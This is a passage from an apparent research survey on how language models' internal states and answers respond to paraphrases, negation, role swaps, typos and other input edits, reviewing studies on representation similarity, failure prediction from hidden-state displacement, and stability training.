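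When the two sentences differed in one feature, pairs with the same roles were more similar than pairs with opposite roles in GPT-2, Llama 2 and Persimmon, but not in BERT. When they differed in two or three features, this was not true of any model, and in GPT-2 the pairs with opposite roles were more similar. People rated the pairs with the same roles as more similar in every case. So three of the models responded to the roles, but so weakly that a slightly larger change in grammar hid the effect.

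The vectors could still contain information about roles, since a similarity score depends on every entry and the roles might affect only a few. To check, Denning and colleagues trained linear classifiers to tell from two sentences' vectors whether the roles were the same, then tested them on grammatical forms that were not in the training data. Accuracy was mostly below 60 percent, and guessing would give 50 percent. The best classifier used vectors from layer 5 of GPT-2, but its accuracy ranged from 32 to 99.5 percent depending on the forms in the test, so it had probably not learned a general rule.

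Attention was much more informative. The researchers repeated the test on BERT using only the ten attention weights between the main words of each sentence. The best head, in layer 11, reached 79 percent. In this head, the verb attended more to the giver than to the receiver in most of the 12 forms, whether the sentence was active or passive.

This is encouraging for attention-based measures, but one head that tracks the roles has little influence on an average over all 144 heads, most of which may respond to position, grammar or particular words. The classifier also learned which weights to use, whereas a distance counts every change in a row equally.

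All four models learned only from predicting words, and the newest is from 2023. Models with more training, especially on following instructions, may represent roles more strongly.

### Replacing one word

Swapping a single word keeps the size of the edit almost constant, so it is a natural way to fill the top row of the table. Periti, Cassotti and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Semantic Change through Lexical Replacements*, did this in BERT and two multilingual encoders, although their aim was to study how words change their meaning over time. They took 4,651 examples from a collection of English text in which each word is labeled with its sense, and replaced one word at a time with:

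- a synonym, such as "unhappiness" for "sadness"
- an antonym, such as "cold" for "hot"
- a hypernym, which is a broader term, such as "fruit" for "banana" (only for nouns and verbs)
- a random word of the same part of speech

They then measured the cosine distance between the original word's vector and the replacement's vector in the same sentence. Because typical distances vary between layers, they divided each result by the average distance for random replacements in that layer. A score of 1 means the replacement is about as far from the original as a random word would be.

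For nouns, adjectives and adverbs, synonyms and antonyms both scored between about 0.6 and 0.8 in the first layer and fell to between 0.5 and 0.6 in later layers. Synonyms of nouns and adjectives ended up somewhat closer to the original than antonyms did, while synonyms and antonyms of adverbs scored similarly throughout. Verbs started higher, at around 0.9, and fell to between 0.6 and 0.7.

The scores do a poor job of separating antonym swaps from edits of the same size that change only the wording, even though an antonym can reverse the meaning of a sentence. This is probably because opposites occur in similar contexts. "I love you" and "I hate you" are both ordinary sentences, so a model trained to predict missing words is likely to learn similar vectors for "love" and "hate".

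Hypernyms of nouns were consistently further from the original than antonyms were. If the distance measured meaning, antonyms should be further away, because someone who ate a banana also ate a fruit, but coffee that is too hot is not too cold. The distance seems to depend more on whether words can replace each other than on whether the sentence remains true.

Periti and colleagues compared only the vectors of the replaced words. Replacing "hot" with "cold" might have a clearer effect on the vectors of the surrounding words, or on a vector for the whole sentence.

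Similar doubts apply to the nearest-token replacements that Conti and colleagues made in film reviews. They describe these edits as preserving the meaning, but they neither asked people to judge the edited reviews nor checked the meaning in any other way. In their own example, the three tokens with input vectors closest to that of "ashamed" are "embarrassed", "proud" and "shame", in that order. Replacing "ashamed" with "proud" would reverse the meaning of the sentence.

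Conti and colleagues consider replacing punctuation marks and numbers unlikely to change the meaning enough to matter. That is plausible for a comma, but a number in a film review may be the rating, and replacing it could change the review's meaning. They also attribute the weaker effects of the two mildest replacements to closeness in meaning to the originals, but closeness of the input vectors explains these effects equally well.

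The same example suggests that later layers may separate opposites better, though it covers only one word in one review. "Proud" is among the five input vectors closest to the hidden vector for "ashamed" up to layer 5 but not after, while "shame" and "embarrassed" remain among the five up to layer 10.

At first sight, Chan and colleagues' experiments on GPT-2 show a much clearer separation between changes of meaning and changes of wording. The researchers replaced words in Wikipedia passages with synonyms or random words and measured the negative log-likelihood, which is higher when the text is harder for the model to predict.

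| Words selected for replacement | Synonyms | Random words |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.92 | 3.92 |
| 5% | 4.21 | 4.67 |
| 30% | 5.43 | 7.38 |
| 50% | 6.07 | 8.56 |

At 30 percent, random words raised the score by 3.46 and synonyms by 1.51. Random words also changed more of the text the model then generated.

However, the two conditions differ in more than meaning. A random word is usually implausible in its context, and the score includes the difficulty of predicting that word. The score would rise even if the model predicted the other words just as well. Function words like "the" have no synonyms in WordNet, the database that supplied the replacements, so the synonym condition may also have changed fewer words.

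The synonyms also don't always preserve the meaning. WordNet lists synonyms separately for each sense of a word, and Chan and colleagues don't describe selecting the right sense. The word "bank" in its financial sense could therefore be replaced with a word for a slope beside a river. La Malfa and colleagues had the same problem with WordNet. Periti and colleagues avoided most such errors by using text with labeled word senses.

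Antonyms would make a better comparison than random words. They fit the context about as well as synonyms do, so a difference in score between synonym and antonym substitutions would be much stronger evidence that the score responds to meaning.

### Negation and logical scope

A single negating word can reverse the meaning of a sentence. *How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested six open-weight models on 648 pairs of prompts that differ only in such a word. In one pair, the models had to complete "An animal that is not an amphibian is a" and the same prompt without "not".

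Each pair has two candidate answers, one correct with the negation and one correct without it, and the test compares the model's scores for the two. Suppose a model scores "frog" 5 points higher than "horse" without the negation but only 2 points higher with it. The gap has shrunk, as it should, so the model has responded to "not", but it would still choose "frog", which is the wrong answer with the negation.

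The gap moved in the right direction for 95 to 98 percent of the pairs, depending on the model. But the models preferred the correct answer for only 45 to 58 percent of the negated prompts, compared with 92 to 97 percent of the prompts without negation.

Random changes would move the gap in the right direction about half the time, so the models' internal states clearly reflect the negation. This is better evidence than a large distance would be, because it depends on the direction of the change and not only its size. But the experiment included no matching surface edits, such as inserting a word that doesn't change the meaning, so it can't show how often a harmless insertion would be scored as a negation.

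Zhou and colleagues also traced the process through Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. Attention first carries information from "not" to the word it negates. In the middle layers, attention then passes a representation of the whole phrase to the end of the prompt. For "not gas", this representation favors words like "solid". The researchers found evidence of such a combined representation in more than 80 percent of the examples. The same attention steps also suppress the negated concept, but less strongly.

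Later attention layers partly undo the model's earlier response to a negation by promoting words that often occur with the negated one, such as "frog" after "amphibian". To test this, Zhou and colleagues restricted attention from a chosen layer onward so that each token could attend only to itself and the first token. With the best choice of layer, which was always in the second half of the model, accuracy on negated prompts rose to between 64 and 69 percent. A stability score taken only from the last layer could therefore underestimate how strongly the model responded to the negation in earlier layers.

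Other small changes in meaning may have weaker effects. Wu and Khosla tested edits that keep many of the original words but change either logical scope, event roles, grammatical hierarchy or discourse structure. For example, "not all the guests left" and "all the guests did not leave" differ in scope, since the second can mean that everyone stayed.

They again correlate the distances between sentences in two models, but for the second model they use the distances between original and edited sentences. They then measure how far the correlation falls. If the edits don't affect the second model's state, the correlation stays the same.

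Changes of scope reduced the correlation substantially more than the other three kinds did. The weaker effect of role changes is consistent with the results of Denning and colleagues, and it was found in a set of 16 models that includes much newer ones than theirs. But scope changes may also involve different words or larger edits than role changes, so the comparison doesn't show how the four kinds of meaning rank in general.

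Wu and Khosla also found that models differ much more in which sentences are close neighbors than in how sentences are arranged overall. On ordinary web text, the correlation between models was about 0.53 over all pairs of inputs but only about 0.10 for nearest neighbors alone. A sentence and its edited versions are usually near neighbors, so a score that separates meaning from wording in one model may fail in another.

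### Do the middle layers carry the meaning?

Several studies suggest that the middle layers represent meaning more clearly than the first and last ones. The most direct evidence comes from Acevedo, Laio and Baroni (2026), in *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*, who studied DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion parameters. They compared about 2,000 short sentences with two kinds of counterpart:

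| | Example |
|---|---|
| Original | We must carefully observe the rules |
| Paraphrase | The rules must be followed with care |
| Same grammar, different meaning | We can barely see the stars |

To calculate their similarity score, they find the closest other original to each original sentence by comparing vectors. Then they check how close the paraphrases of these two sentences are to each other, compared with all the other paraphrases. They repeat the process starting from the paraphrases. The score is about 1 if the nearest neighbors are always the same in both sets, and 0 if the two sets are unrelated. Stretching or rotating all the vectors together does not affect the score because it uses only the ranking of distances.

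Similarity between originals and paraphrases was low in the early layers, high in the middle ones, and fell again only at the last layer. Similarity between sentences with the same grammar was roughly constant across layers. It stayed above 0.7 in every layer when the researchers concatenated the vectors of the last few tokens, and above 0.4 when they averaged them.

To check that the central layers encode meaning, Acevedo and colleagues translated each sentence into six languages and averaged the vectors of the translations. The translations share a meaning but few words, so the average should mostly represent the meaning. The researchers then removed the part of each sentence's vector that pointed in the same direction as this average. This made paraphrases much less similar, mainly in the central layers, but had little effect on the similarity between sentences with the same grammar.

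This method might also improve stability scores. Acevedo and colleagues used cosine similarity to look for each sentence's paraphrase among all the paraphrases. In the best layer, the correct one ranked in the top three 85 percent of the time. This fell to 66 percent when they removed the meaning component, but rose to 90 percent when they instead removed a grammar component, the average of other sentences with the same sequence of parts of speech. Removing grammar may therefore make paraphrases easier to identify by cosine similarity. The evidence is mixed, though, because removing the grammar component lowered the neighborhood score for paraphrases.

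The sentences had at most ten words, and the two components together accounted for no more than about 40 percent of a vector's squared length. More importantly, the experiment included no sentences that keep the original's topic but change its meaning, such as negations or role swaps. A paraphrase about rules is fairly easy to tell from a sentence about stars because the topics differ. The central layers might place a negation or role swap just as close to the original as a true paraphrase. That would reconcile these results with those of Denning and colleagues, who found that role swaps were closer to the original than passives across the layers of their models.

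Computer code allows surface edits that clearly preserve meaning, because the rules of a programming language determine whether two versions do the same thing. *TOKDRIFT* (Li, Deng and Nie, 2025) renames variables (for example, from "closestPair" to "closest_pair") and adds optional spaces. Neither edit affects what the program does, but both can change the tokens. In one example, the tokenizer splits ".factorial" into ".factor" and "ial", but splits ". factorial" into "." and " factorial".

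One test in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B compared the vectors of the last token in each changed sequence. Their cosine similarity was close to 0 at the input, rose and usually leveled off in the middle layers, and fell at the last layer. A low starting value is expected, since the two tokens are often different. The later rise suggests that the model gives the two spellings of the same name similar representations.

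The two exceptions were edits that put a space inside an empty pair of parentheses or between a closing parenthesis and a dot. For these, similarity stayed low in the middle layers. Li and colleagues conclude that the model treats the two versions as different in meaning. Alternatively, the model may never have learned that they are equivalent, because the versions with a space are rare. In Java code on GitHub, they are only 0.14 and 0.06 percent as common as the versions without one.

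The edits changed the vectors in detectable ways even where similarity was high. Li and colleagues subtracted the original vectors from the edited ones in a middle layer and plotted the differences in two dimensions. The differences from renaming and spacing edits formed clearly separate groups, so the layer still contained information about how the code was written.

This experiment covers only the left column of the two-by-two test. High similarity in the middle layers would be good evidence of sensitivity to meaning if small edits that change what the program does, such as replacing "<" with ">", gave much lower scores. The experiment did not include such edits, so the scores might be high simply because the middle layers represent most tokens in the same context similarly.

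In *Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance*, Huang, Padó and Weeber (2026) asked Gemma 3 and Qwen3 models with 4 to 14 billion parameters how strongly they agreed with political statements. The researchers also rewrote the statements in ways that either preserved or reversed the meaning. When a rewrite changed a model's response, they used activation patching to find where in the model the change arose, restoring the original state at the final position one layer at a time.

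Patching worked best in the middle-to-late layers for both kinds of rewrite, so the layer in which a change takes effect doesn't show whether the meaning has changed. But the researchers patched only the final position, where the model combines everything into an answer. The two kinds of rewrite could differ earlier, at the positions of the changed words.

### How to test the original scores

The statements that Huang and colleagues used would be a good starting point for testing token identifiability and self-attention distance. One statement says that event organizers should be able to request a vaccination certificate. The dataset contains up to six rewrites of each statement:

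| Rewrite | Example of the change | Meaning | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | should not be able to request | Reversed | 239 |
| Opposite | should be unable to request | Reversed | 239 |
| Support verb | make a request for | Preserved | 122 |
| Passive | to be requested by organizers | Preserved | 194 |
| It-cleft | it is the certificate that organizers should … | Preserved | 236 |
| Wh-cleft | what organizers should be able to request is … | Preserved | 238 |

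The first three are small edits, and the last three rearrange much of the sentence. The set lacks large edits that change the meaning, which a researcher could create by negating the passives and clefts. Huang and colleagues checked all the rewrites by hand, but they acknowledge that small differences in meaning may remain.

Token identifiability is unlikely to distinguish a change of meaning from a change of wording. If we insert "never" or "once" into "the dog bit the man" and leave the new word out of the matching, the other five words will probably match correctly in both cases. If the vectors mainly reflect word identity, the words will also match correctly after the role swap "the man bit the dog", so the score would stay high although the meaning has changed.

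Self-attention distance is more likely to distinguish the two, but only for individual heads. For example, the verb in one head might always attend to whoever performs the action. "Bit" would then attend to "dog" in both "the dog bit the man" and "the dog once bit the man", as would "bitten" in "the man was bitten by the dog". In "the man bit the dog", "bit" would attend to "man" instead. If we match "bit" with "bitten" and ignore the added words, the verb's row would have a distance of 0 for both surface edits and a high distance for the role swap.

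A head that always attends to the previous word can't distinguish a harmless adverb from a negation. Inserting "once" moves the verb's attention from "dog" to "once", and inserting "never" moves it to "never", so the distance is the same for both. The head that tracks who performs the action would miss the negation too, since "never" doesn't change who would have done the biting. A researcher would therefore have to use one set of sentences to select heads for each kind of meaning, and another to measure their AUC.

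## Do stable internals mean stable answers?

When an edit to the input changes a model's internal state only slightly, a wrong answer is less likely but still possible. Whether the answer changes also depends on how far its score was above the alternatives before the edit, and on the direction in which the internal state moves.

### How much do answers still vary?

Typos and odd formatting still lower language models' accuracy by several percentage points. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, edited the questions in six multiple-choice benchmarks and compared the accuracy of eight models before and after. The table gives the average percentage of correct answers for five of the models.

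| Model | Original | Typos | Random extra spaces | Added quotation marks | Changed syntax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6 | 74.4 | 72.2 | 76.8 | 78.3 |
| GPT-5 | 74.0 | 64.7 | 69.5 | 73.2 | 68.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 81.5 | 74.0 | 80.1 | 76.9 | 81.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.4 | 58.9 | 60.9 | 59.8 | 65.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.5 | 34.2 | 34.1 | 21.9 | 45.3 |

The typo condition was harsh, since each word had a 50 percent chance of being misspelled. But adding five quotation marks to each end of the text, which changes no words, halved the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B. A single edit of any kind changed the ranking of the six open-weight models in 63 percent of cases.

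Newer models may lose less, since Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 both date from 2025 and GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning. But reasoning alone didn't help Claude Opus 4.5 much, as its average loss from three word-level edits fell only from 2.79 to 2.38 points when it reasoned step by step.

Few of these losses seem to come from edits that changed a question's meaning. A language model checked 2,400 questions edited in the four riskiest ways and found only five that had lost information needed for the answer. Its judgments matched those of human experts 94 percent of the time.

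Romanou and colleagues also split the variation in a model's results into two parts:

total variance = variance between questions + average variance within a question

For example, a model might get one question right in all four wordings and another in only two. It is then right 75 percent of the time, so the total variance is 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875. The two questions' averages, 1 and 0.5, have a variance of 0.0625. The variances within the questions, 0 and 0.25, average 0.125, so the wording accounts for two-thirds of the total. In the experiment, it accounted for roughly half in most of the open-weight models and more than a quarter in the two commercial ones. Each model answered each version only once, so these shares also include any random variation in its answers.

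Romanou and colleagues ran the original and edited questions through an embedding model, which converts a text into a single vector. The vectors looked very similar, with an average cosine similarity of 0.962 for all edits except paraphrases. But the embedding model was not one of the models that answered the questions, and there is no figure for unrelated questions to compare with 0.962.

Paraphrases usually did little damage, but they can do much more when someone chooses them to cause errors. Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination-R1*, trained a 3-billion-parameter model to write paraphrases that keep the meaning of a factual question but lead other models to wrong answers. They tested each model only on questions it had answered correctly in the original wording. On SimpleQuestions, a set of short factual questions, a single paraphrase led GPT-5 to a wrong answer 9.9 percent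 of the time, and at least one of five paraphrases did so for 26.0 percent of the questions. The figures for the much smaller Qwen2.5-3B were 40.1 and 86.7 percent.

Some of these failures may have occurred because the paraphrase changed the meaning, since a language model checked whether each paraphrase was faithful. On TruthfulQA, another question set, the model accepted 87 percent of single paraphrases, while people accepted 83 percent of a smaller sample.

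### Predicting failures from the internal state

Hu and colleagues tested whether internal changes predict which rewrites lead to a wrong answer. They took 500 questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and paired each with six published types of rewrite, such as cleft sentences and irrelevant additions. Qwen3-32B answered 399 of the originals correctly and Gemma 4 31B answered 428. For each model, the researchers kept only these questions and counted a rewrite as a failure if the model chose a wrong option. Qwen failed on 193 of 2,394 rewrites (8.1 percent) and Gemma on 185 of 2,568 (7.2 percent).

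They used three quantities to predict the failures:

- The answer margin is the model's score for the correct option minus its score for the strongest rival, measured on the original question. With scores of 12 and 9, the margin is 3.
- Displacement is the Euclidean distance between the clean and perturbed vectors at the last token of the prompt, at a chosen layer.
- Gain is the displacement at a later layer divided by the displacement at the earlier one. If the displacement grows from 60 to 96, the gain is 1.6.

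For Qwen, the two layers were 52 and 54 out of 64. For Gemma, they were 38 and 45 out of 60. A logistic regression combined the three quantities into one risk score:

log-odds of failure = β₀ + β₁ × margin + β₂ × displacement + β₃ × gain

It put the three quantities on a common scale, then fitted the weights (β) to part of the data. A small margin, a large displacement and a high gain each raised the predicted risk.

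Hu and colleagues report the AUROC, another name for the AUC. Here it is the probability that a randomly chosen failed rewrite has a higher risk score than a randomly chosen successful one, so guessing would again give 0.5.

In Qwen, the margin alone had an AUROC of 0.869, and adding displacement and gain raised it to 0.953. In Gemma, the figures were 0.787 and 0.910. The researchers always tested the score on questions and types of rewrite they had not used to fit its weights. A score fitted to one model also worked on the other, with an AUROC of 0.900 for Gemma and 0.943 for Qwen.

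Internal change therefore helps predict failures, but much of the predictive power comes from the margin, which is measured from a single run. If the right answer scores only slightly above the next best, a small disturbance can change the model's answer, but a larger margin can take a much larger disturbance to overturn.

The layer also affects how well stability predicts which answers will change. Halfway through Qwen, displacement alone had an AUROC of 0.462, slightly worse than guessing, so a stability score from the middle of this model would be almost useless for this purpose. The combined score improved steadily from layer 48 to layer 54 and was worse again at layer 56.

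Some questions are easier to disturb than others, which could explain part of the result. To rule this out, Hu and colleagues compared different rewrites of the same question, using the 92 questions for which Qwen failed on some rewrites but not on others. The margin is the same for every rewrite of a question, so it can't predict which ones fail. An increase of one standard deviation in displacement (on a logarithmic scale) multiplied the odds of failure by 2.54, and the same increase in gain multiplied them by 5.46. For example, a 9 percent chance of failure (odds of 1 to 10) would rise to 20 percent with the increase in displacement, or to 35 percent with the increase in gain.

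### How reliable is the prediction?

The score did less well on questions from ReClor, a test of logical reasoning. Hu and colleagues kept the weights from MMLU and applied the score to rewrites of the ReClor questions. For Qwen, its AUROC was 0.926, lower than the 0.956 for the margin alone. It also overestimated the risk, predicting an average failure rate of 10.0 percent when 2.5 percent of the rewrites failed.

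This comparison is imprecise because Qwen failed on only 15 of the 604 rewrites. Changing the rank of a single failure can shift the AUROC by up to 1/15, or 0.067, more than twice the gap between the two scores. Replacing gain with the displacement at layer 54 raised the AUROC to 0.978, but the researchers developed this version after seeing the first result.

A search for fragile rewrites gives stronger evidence for the score. Hu and colleagues had a language model rewrite 241 new MMLU questions and repeatedly kept the rewrites with the highest risk scores, without looking at Qwen's answers. Qwen failed on 20.0 percent of the final selection, compared with 2.5 percent of a low-risk control group. Within the final selection, the score predicted failures with an AUROC of 0.886, compared with 0.709 for the margin alone. Among all the rewrites tested, failures had smaller margins and larger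 displacements than successes. The average gain was 1.80 for failures and 1.58 for successes, so a disturbance can grow without leading to a wrong answer.

Hu and colleagues chose the layers that best predicted failures on the same MMLU questions used to compute the AUROCs of 0.953 and 0.910, so those scores are probably somewhat too high.

The rewrites were also probably not all surface edits. An AI-assisted audit of 100 questions rejected the compound sentences and both kinds of cleft because they did not clearly preserve the task. It accepted all the examples of two other types and 61 of the 100 irrelevant additions. Qwen's AUROC was almost the same for accepted rewrites (0.953) as for rejected ones (0.961), so the score may predict wrong answers equally well whether or not the meaning has changed. But the accepted set contained only 19 failures, and Hu and colleagues describe the audit's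 labels as preliminary.

### Equal changes can have opposite effects

Displacement and gain measure only the size of a change. Whether the change threatens the answer also depends on its direction.

Take a state with two entries, where the first is the score for the correct answer and the second is the score for its rival. The original question gives (5, 2), so the margin is 3. Three rewrites each move the state by the same distance, √8 or about 2.8:

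| Rewrite | Change | New state | New margin | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (−2, +2) | (3, 4) | −1 | Wrong |
| B | (+2, +2) | (7, 4) | 3 | Right |
| C | (+2, −2) | (7, 0) | 7 | Right |

If the displacement at the earlier layer was 1.4 in all three cases, the gain is 2 each time. The three rewrites then have the same original margin, displacement and gain, so they have the same risk score. But only A leads to a wrong answer, and C makes the right answer safer.

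To include direction, we can use the gradient of the margin, which shows how much a small increase in each entry would raise or lower the margin. In the example, the gradient is (1, −1). If we multiply each entry of the change by the matching entry of the gradient and add the products, we get −4 for A, 0 for B and +4 for C, which are exactly the changes in the margin.

A real model is not this simple, because the layers after the measured state respond nonlinearly. But adding a similar, gradient-based measure improved the prediction of failures on ReClor. In a later run with 14 failures, Hu and colleagues fitted the score to ReClor and found an AUROC of 0.954 for the margin alone, 0.974 with displacement and gain, and 1.000 with the gradient-based measure. Fourteen failures are too few to show that prediction would be perfect in general. The calculation also requires the original question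 and its correct answer, so it could not warn an ordinary user of a mistake.

Chan and colleagues' experiments on GPT-2 and Qwen2.5 also showed that a larger geometric change doesn't necessarily do more damage to predictions.

### Changing the direction directly

Hu and colleagues tested whether direction matters by editing Qwen's internal state. For 72 failed rewrites, they moved the last token's vector at layer 54 halfway toward its value for the original question (the clean direction), which repaired 51.4 percent of the failures. Moving the vector equally far in random directions repaired only 2.8 percent, and moving it at right angles to the clean direction repaired 1.6 percent.

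This shows that disturbing the state does not by itself explain the repair. But moving the state toward the clean vector also reduces its displacement, so the experiment doesn't fully separate the effect of direction from that of distance.

Another experiment does this better. It splits the difference at layer 54 into a part that points along the difference at layer 52 and a part at right angles to it:

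difference at layer 54 = (1 + q) × difference at layer 52 + r

gain² = (1 + q)² + ρ², where ρ = ‖r‖ / displacement at layer 52

If the difference changes from (3, 0) to (3, 4), then q is 0 and r is (0, 4). The length grows from 3 to 5, so the gain is 5/3, and all the growth comes from the right-angle part. In Qwen, the squared gain was 0.44 higher for failed rewrites than for successful rewrites of the same question, and the right-angle part also accounted for most of that increase (0.38).

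Hu and colleagues then replaced this part's direction with one from a successful rewrite of the same question but kept its length, so displacement and gain stayed the same apart from rounding. This repaired 33 of 44 failures, or 75 percent. Random directions repaired about 39 percent, which suggests that the original direction was unusually harmful and almost any other was better. In the reverse test, directions from failed rewrites caused 34 percent of successful rewrites to fail, compared with about 1 percent for random directions.

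This is strong evidence that direction matters even when the sizes are fixed, although only 44 questions met the numerical requirements. A repeat on ReClor, with just seven suitable questions, repaired five of seven failures and caused two of seven successes to fail.

In a larger set of 187 failures, Hu and colleagues completely replaced the last token's vector at layer 54 with the clean vector, and 19 percent of the answers were still wrong. The later layers could still draw on the other tokens of the rewritten question. A perfectly stable last-token vector at layer 54 therefore doesn't guarantee a stable answer.

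Whether a rewrite is harmful seems to depend on details such as which letter marks the correct answer, and there is no sign of a single harmful direction that a model could learn to avoid. Hu and colleagues put the answer options of rewritten ReClor questions in four different orders. Of the 32 rewrites that failed in at least one order, 28 failed in only one, and none failed in all four.

Making the state more stable can be counterproductive. In one test, Hu and colleagues restored the clean output of an attention layer, mostly in layer 54. This reduced the later displacement by about 10 percent on average but had no clear average effect on the margin. An exploratory analysis suggests this was because moving toward the clean state tended to undo a rewrite's effect on the margin, which helped when the rewrite had lowered the margin but hurt when it had raised it.

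### When does the wrong answer appear?

A perturbed run can look normal through most of the layers and diverge only near the end. Yu and colleagues examined this in Qwen2.5-3B with the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to the hidden state at each layer to show roughly what the model would predict if it stopped there. They compared the probability of the right answer's first token with that of the first token of the wrong answer the model gave after the paraphrase.

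In one example from Yu and colleagues, the right answer was "Greek", but one paraphrase led to "film" and another to "English". The preference for "Greek" grew in the later layers with the original wording, but with the paraphrases those layers shifted toward the wrong answers. This fits Hu and colleagues' finding about late layers in Qwen3-32B. However, Yu and colleagues show only a few selected cases, so we don't know how common the pattern is.

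They also report that the vectors for a question and its answer together moved further when a paraphrase caused a mistake. This is weak evidence of internal instability, because the text in those cases contains a wrong answer instead of a right one. We would expect the vectors to differ more even if the model had processed both questions the same way.

### The right information with the wrong output

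A model may give a wrong answer even though its internal state contains enough information for the right one. In *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, Venkatesh (2026) asked five small models how many times "apple" appeared in a list. For ten apples, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B answered 8, and Llama-3.2-3B answered 14. Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B answered correctly.

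Venkatesh then trained linear probes to estimate the number of apples from the last token's vector, using lists of 3 to 15. In Llama-3.2-1B, the probes explained more than 99 percent of the variation in the count at every layer after the input embeddings, including layer 14 of 16, where the wrong answer first appeared. According to the logit lens, the leading number was 12 before that layer's feed-forward network and 8 after it.

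Venkatesh concludes that the model represents the count correctly and that the feed-forward network overwrites it. The probe results are also consistent with a simpler explanation, in which the probe works out the number of apples from position alone, since a longer list moves the last token to a later position. The model may never have used that position information as a count.

Removing the suspected cause did not fix the error either. With the layer 14 network's output set to zero, Llama-3.2-1B still answered 8 for ten apples, and its answer for lists of 12 and 15 changed from 8 to 16. In Llama-3.2-3B, replacing a similar network's output with its average on other prompts changed the answer for ten apples from 14 to 11. These networks affect the answer, but they don't simply block a correct count. Most of the internal analysis used a single prompt per condition.

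The experiment includes an example of undesirable stability. Llama-3.2-1B answered 8 for every list length tested between 8 and 15. Adding an apple changes the meaning of the input, so the answer should have changed each time.

Average attention scores don't always reveal such errors. Qwen2.5-3B correctly counted ten apples, but when Venkatesh replaced one of them with "banana", it still answered 10. The attention entropy over the list, averaged across all layers, was almost the same in both cases, at 2.04 and 2.03. Yet attention did respond to the edit in 10 of the 36 layers, where the banana received much more attention than a typical apple, usually two to four times as much.

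### Does training for stability help?

Training can make a model's outputs more consistent, but there is little evidence that it works by stabilizing attention. Li and colleagues developed their method for summarization, where a small error can matter a lot. If a typo in a medical article changes one dose in an otherwise identical summary, a score for the overall similarity of the two summaries will hardly fall.

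Their method uses LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that freezes the original weights and learns a small correction, called an adapter, for selected weight matrices. The correction to a matrix is BAᵀ, where B and A are two narrow matrices. The training loss has three terms:

loss = ordinary task loss + λ₁ × segment drift + λ₂ × adapter size

To calculate segment drift, Li and colleagues run the clean and perturbed articles through the model with the same reference summary. They divide the summary into segments, average the token vectors in each one and match the segments between the two runs. The drift d of a segment is based on 1 minus the cosine similarity between the matched vectors. The penalty combines the average drift with a formula that approximates the largest drift:

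segment drift = average of d + (1/β) × log Σ exp(β × d)

If three segments drift by 0.02 and one drifts by 0.30, the average drift is only 0.09. With β = 20, the other term is about 0.30, so training focuses on the one unstable segment.

The adapter-size term is a proxy for attention change. It multiplies the norms of A and B for each adapted query and key matrix and sums the products. Large corrections to these matrices could amplify the effect of a typo on the attention weights, so keeping the corrections small may limit it. Directly penalizing changes in every attention matrix would take a lot of computation and might make training unstable.

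The table compares the method with two earlier ones, R3F and SMART, which encourage consistency over the whole output. It shows 1 minus the BERTScore between the summaries of the clean and perturbed inputs, averaged over typos with deletions, synonyms and paraphrases. BERTScore measures how similar two texts are by comparing their contextual vectors, so a lower value in the table means a more stable summary.

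| Model | Training data | Test data | R3F | SMART | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART | CNN/DailyMail | CNN/DailyMail | 0.624 | 0.182 | 0.196 |
| BART | XSum | XSum | 0.432 | 0.222 | 0.214 |
| T5 | PubMed | PubMed | 0.568 | 0.609 | 0.178 |
| Mistral-7B | PubMed | PubMed | 0.519 | 0.488 | 0.553 |
| BART | CNN/DailyMail | PubMed | 0.629 | 0.333 | 0.187 |
| BART | XSum | CNN/DailyMail | 0.669 | 0.350 | 0.272 |

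The method did best when BART summarized text unlike its training data and when T5 summarized articles from PubMed, a biomedical collection. With BART on familiar data, it did about as well as SMART. With Mistral-7B, the largest and newest of the three models, its summaries were the least stable of the three methods by this measure.

The Mistral result also raises doubts about adapter size as a proxy. Li and colleagues' method kept the adapter much smaller than SMART did, scoring 58 versus 462 on a complexity measure based on adapter size, yet its summaries changed more. This is possibly because the penalty applies only to the adapter. If the adapter were zero, the penalty would be zero too, but the original model could still be very sensitive to typos.

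Li and colleagues did not measure whether attention became more stable. They also left ablations to future work, including versions trained with only the segment penalty or only the adapter penalty. It is therefore unclear which part of the method caused the improvements.

A simpler approach is to train a model on difficult paraphrases paired with the correct answers. Yu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B this way on paraphrases of SimpleQuestions and tested it on up to eight new paraphrases per question.

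| Test questions | Version | Right on every paraphrase | Right on at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQuestions | Original | 6.1% | 38.3% |
| SimpleQuestions | Fine-tuned | 16.9% | 35.4% |
| PopQA | Original | 3.8% | 24.3% |
| PopQA | Fine-tuned | 8.1% | 23.0% |

The fine-tuned model answered every paraphrase of a question correctly more than twice as often, including on PopQA, which was not in its training data. But the number of questions it answered correctly in at least one wording fell slightly, so the gain came more from consistency than from new knowledge. The improvement was similar when other models wrote the test paraphrases.

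Yu and colleagues did not compare this with fine-tuning on the original questions, so some of the improvement may come from practice with short factual answers. They also did not measure displacement, gain or attention before and after training, so the model may have become more consistent without becoming more stable internally.
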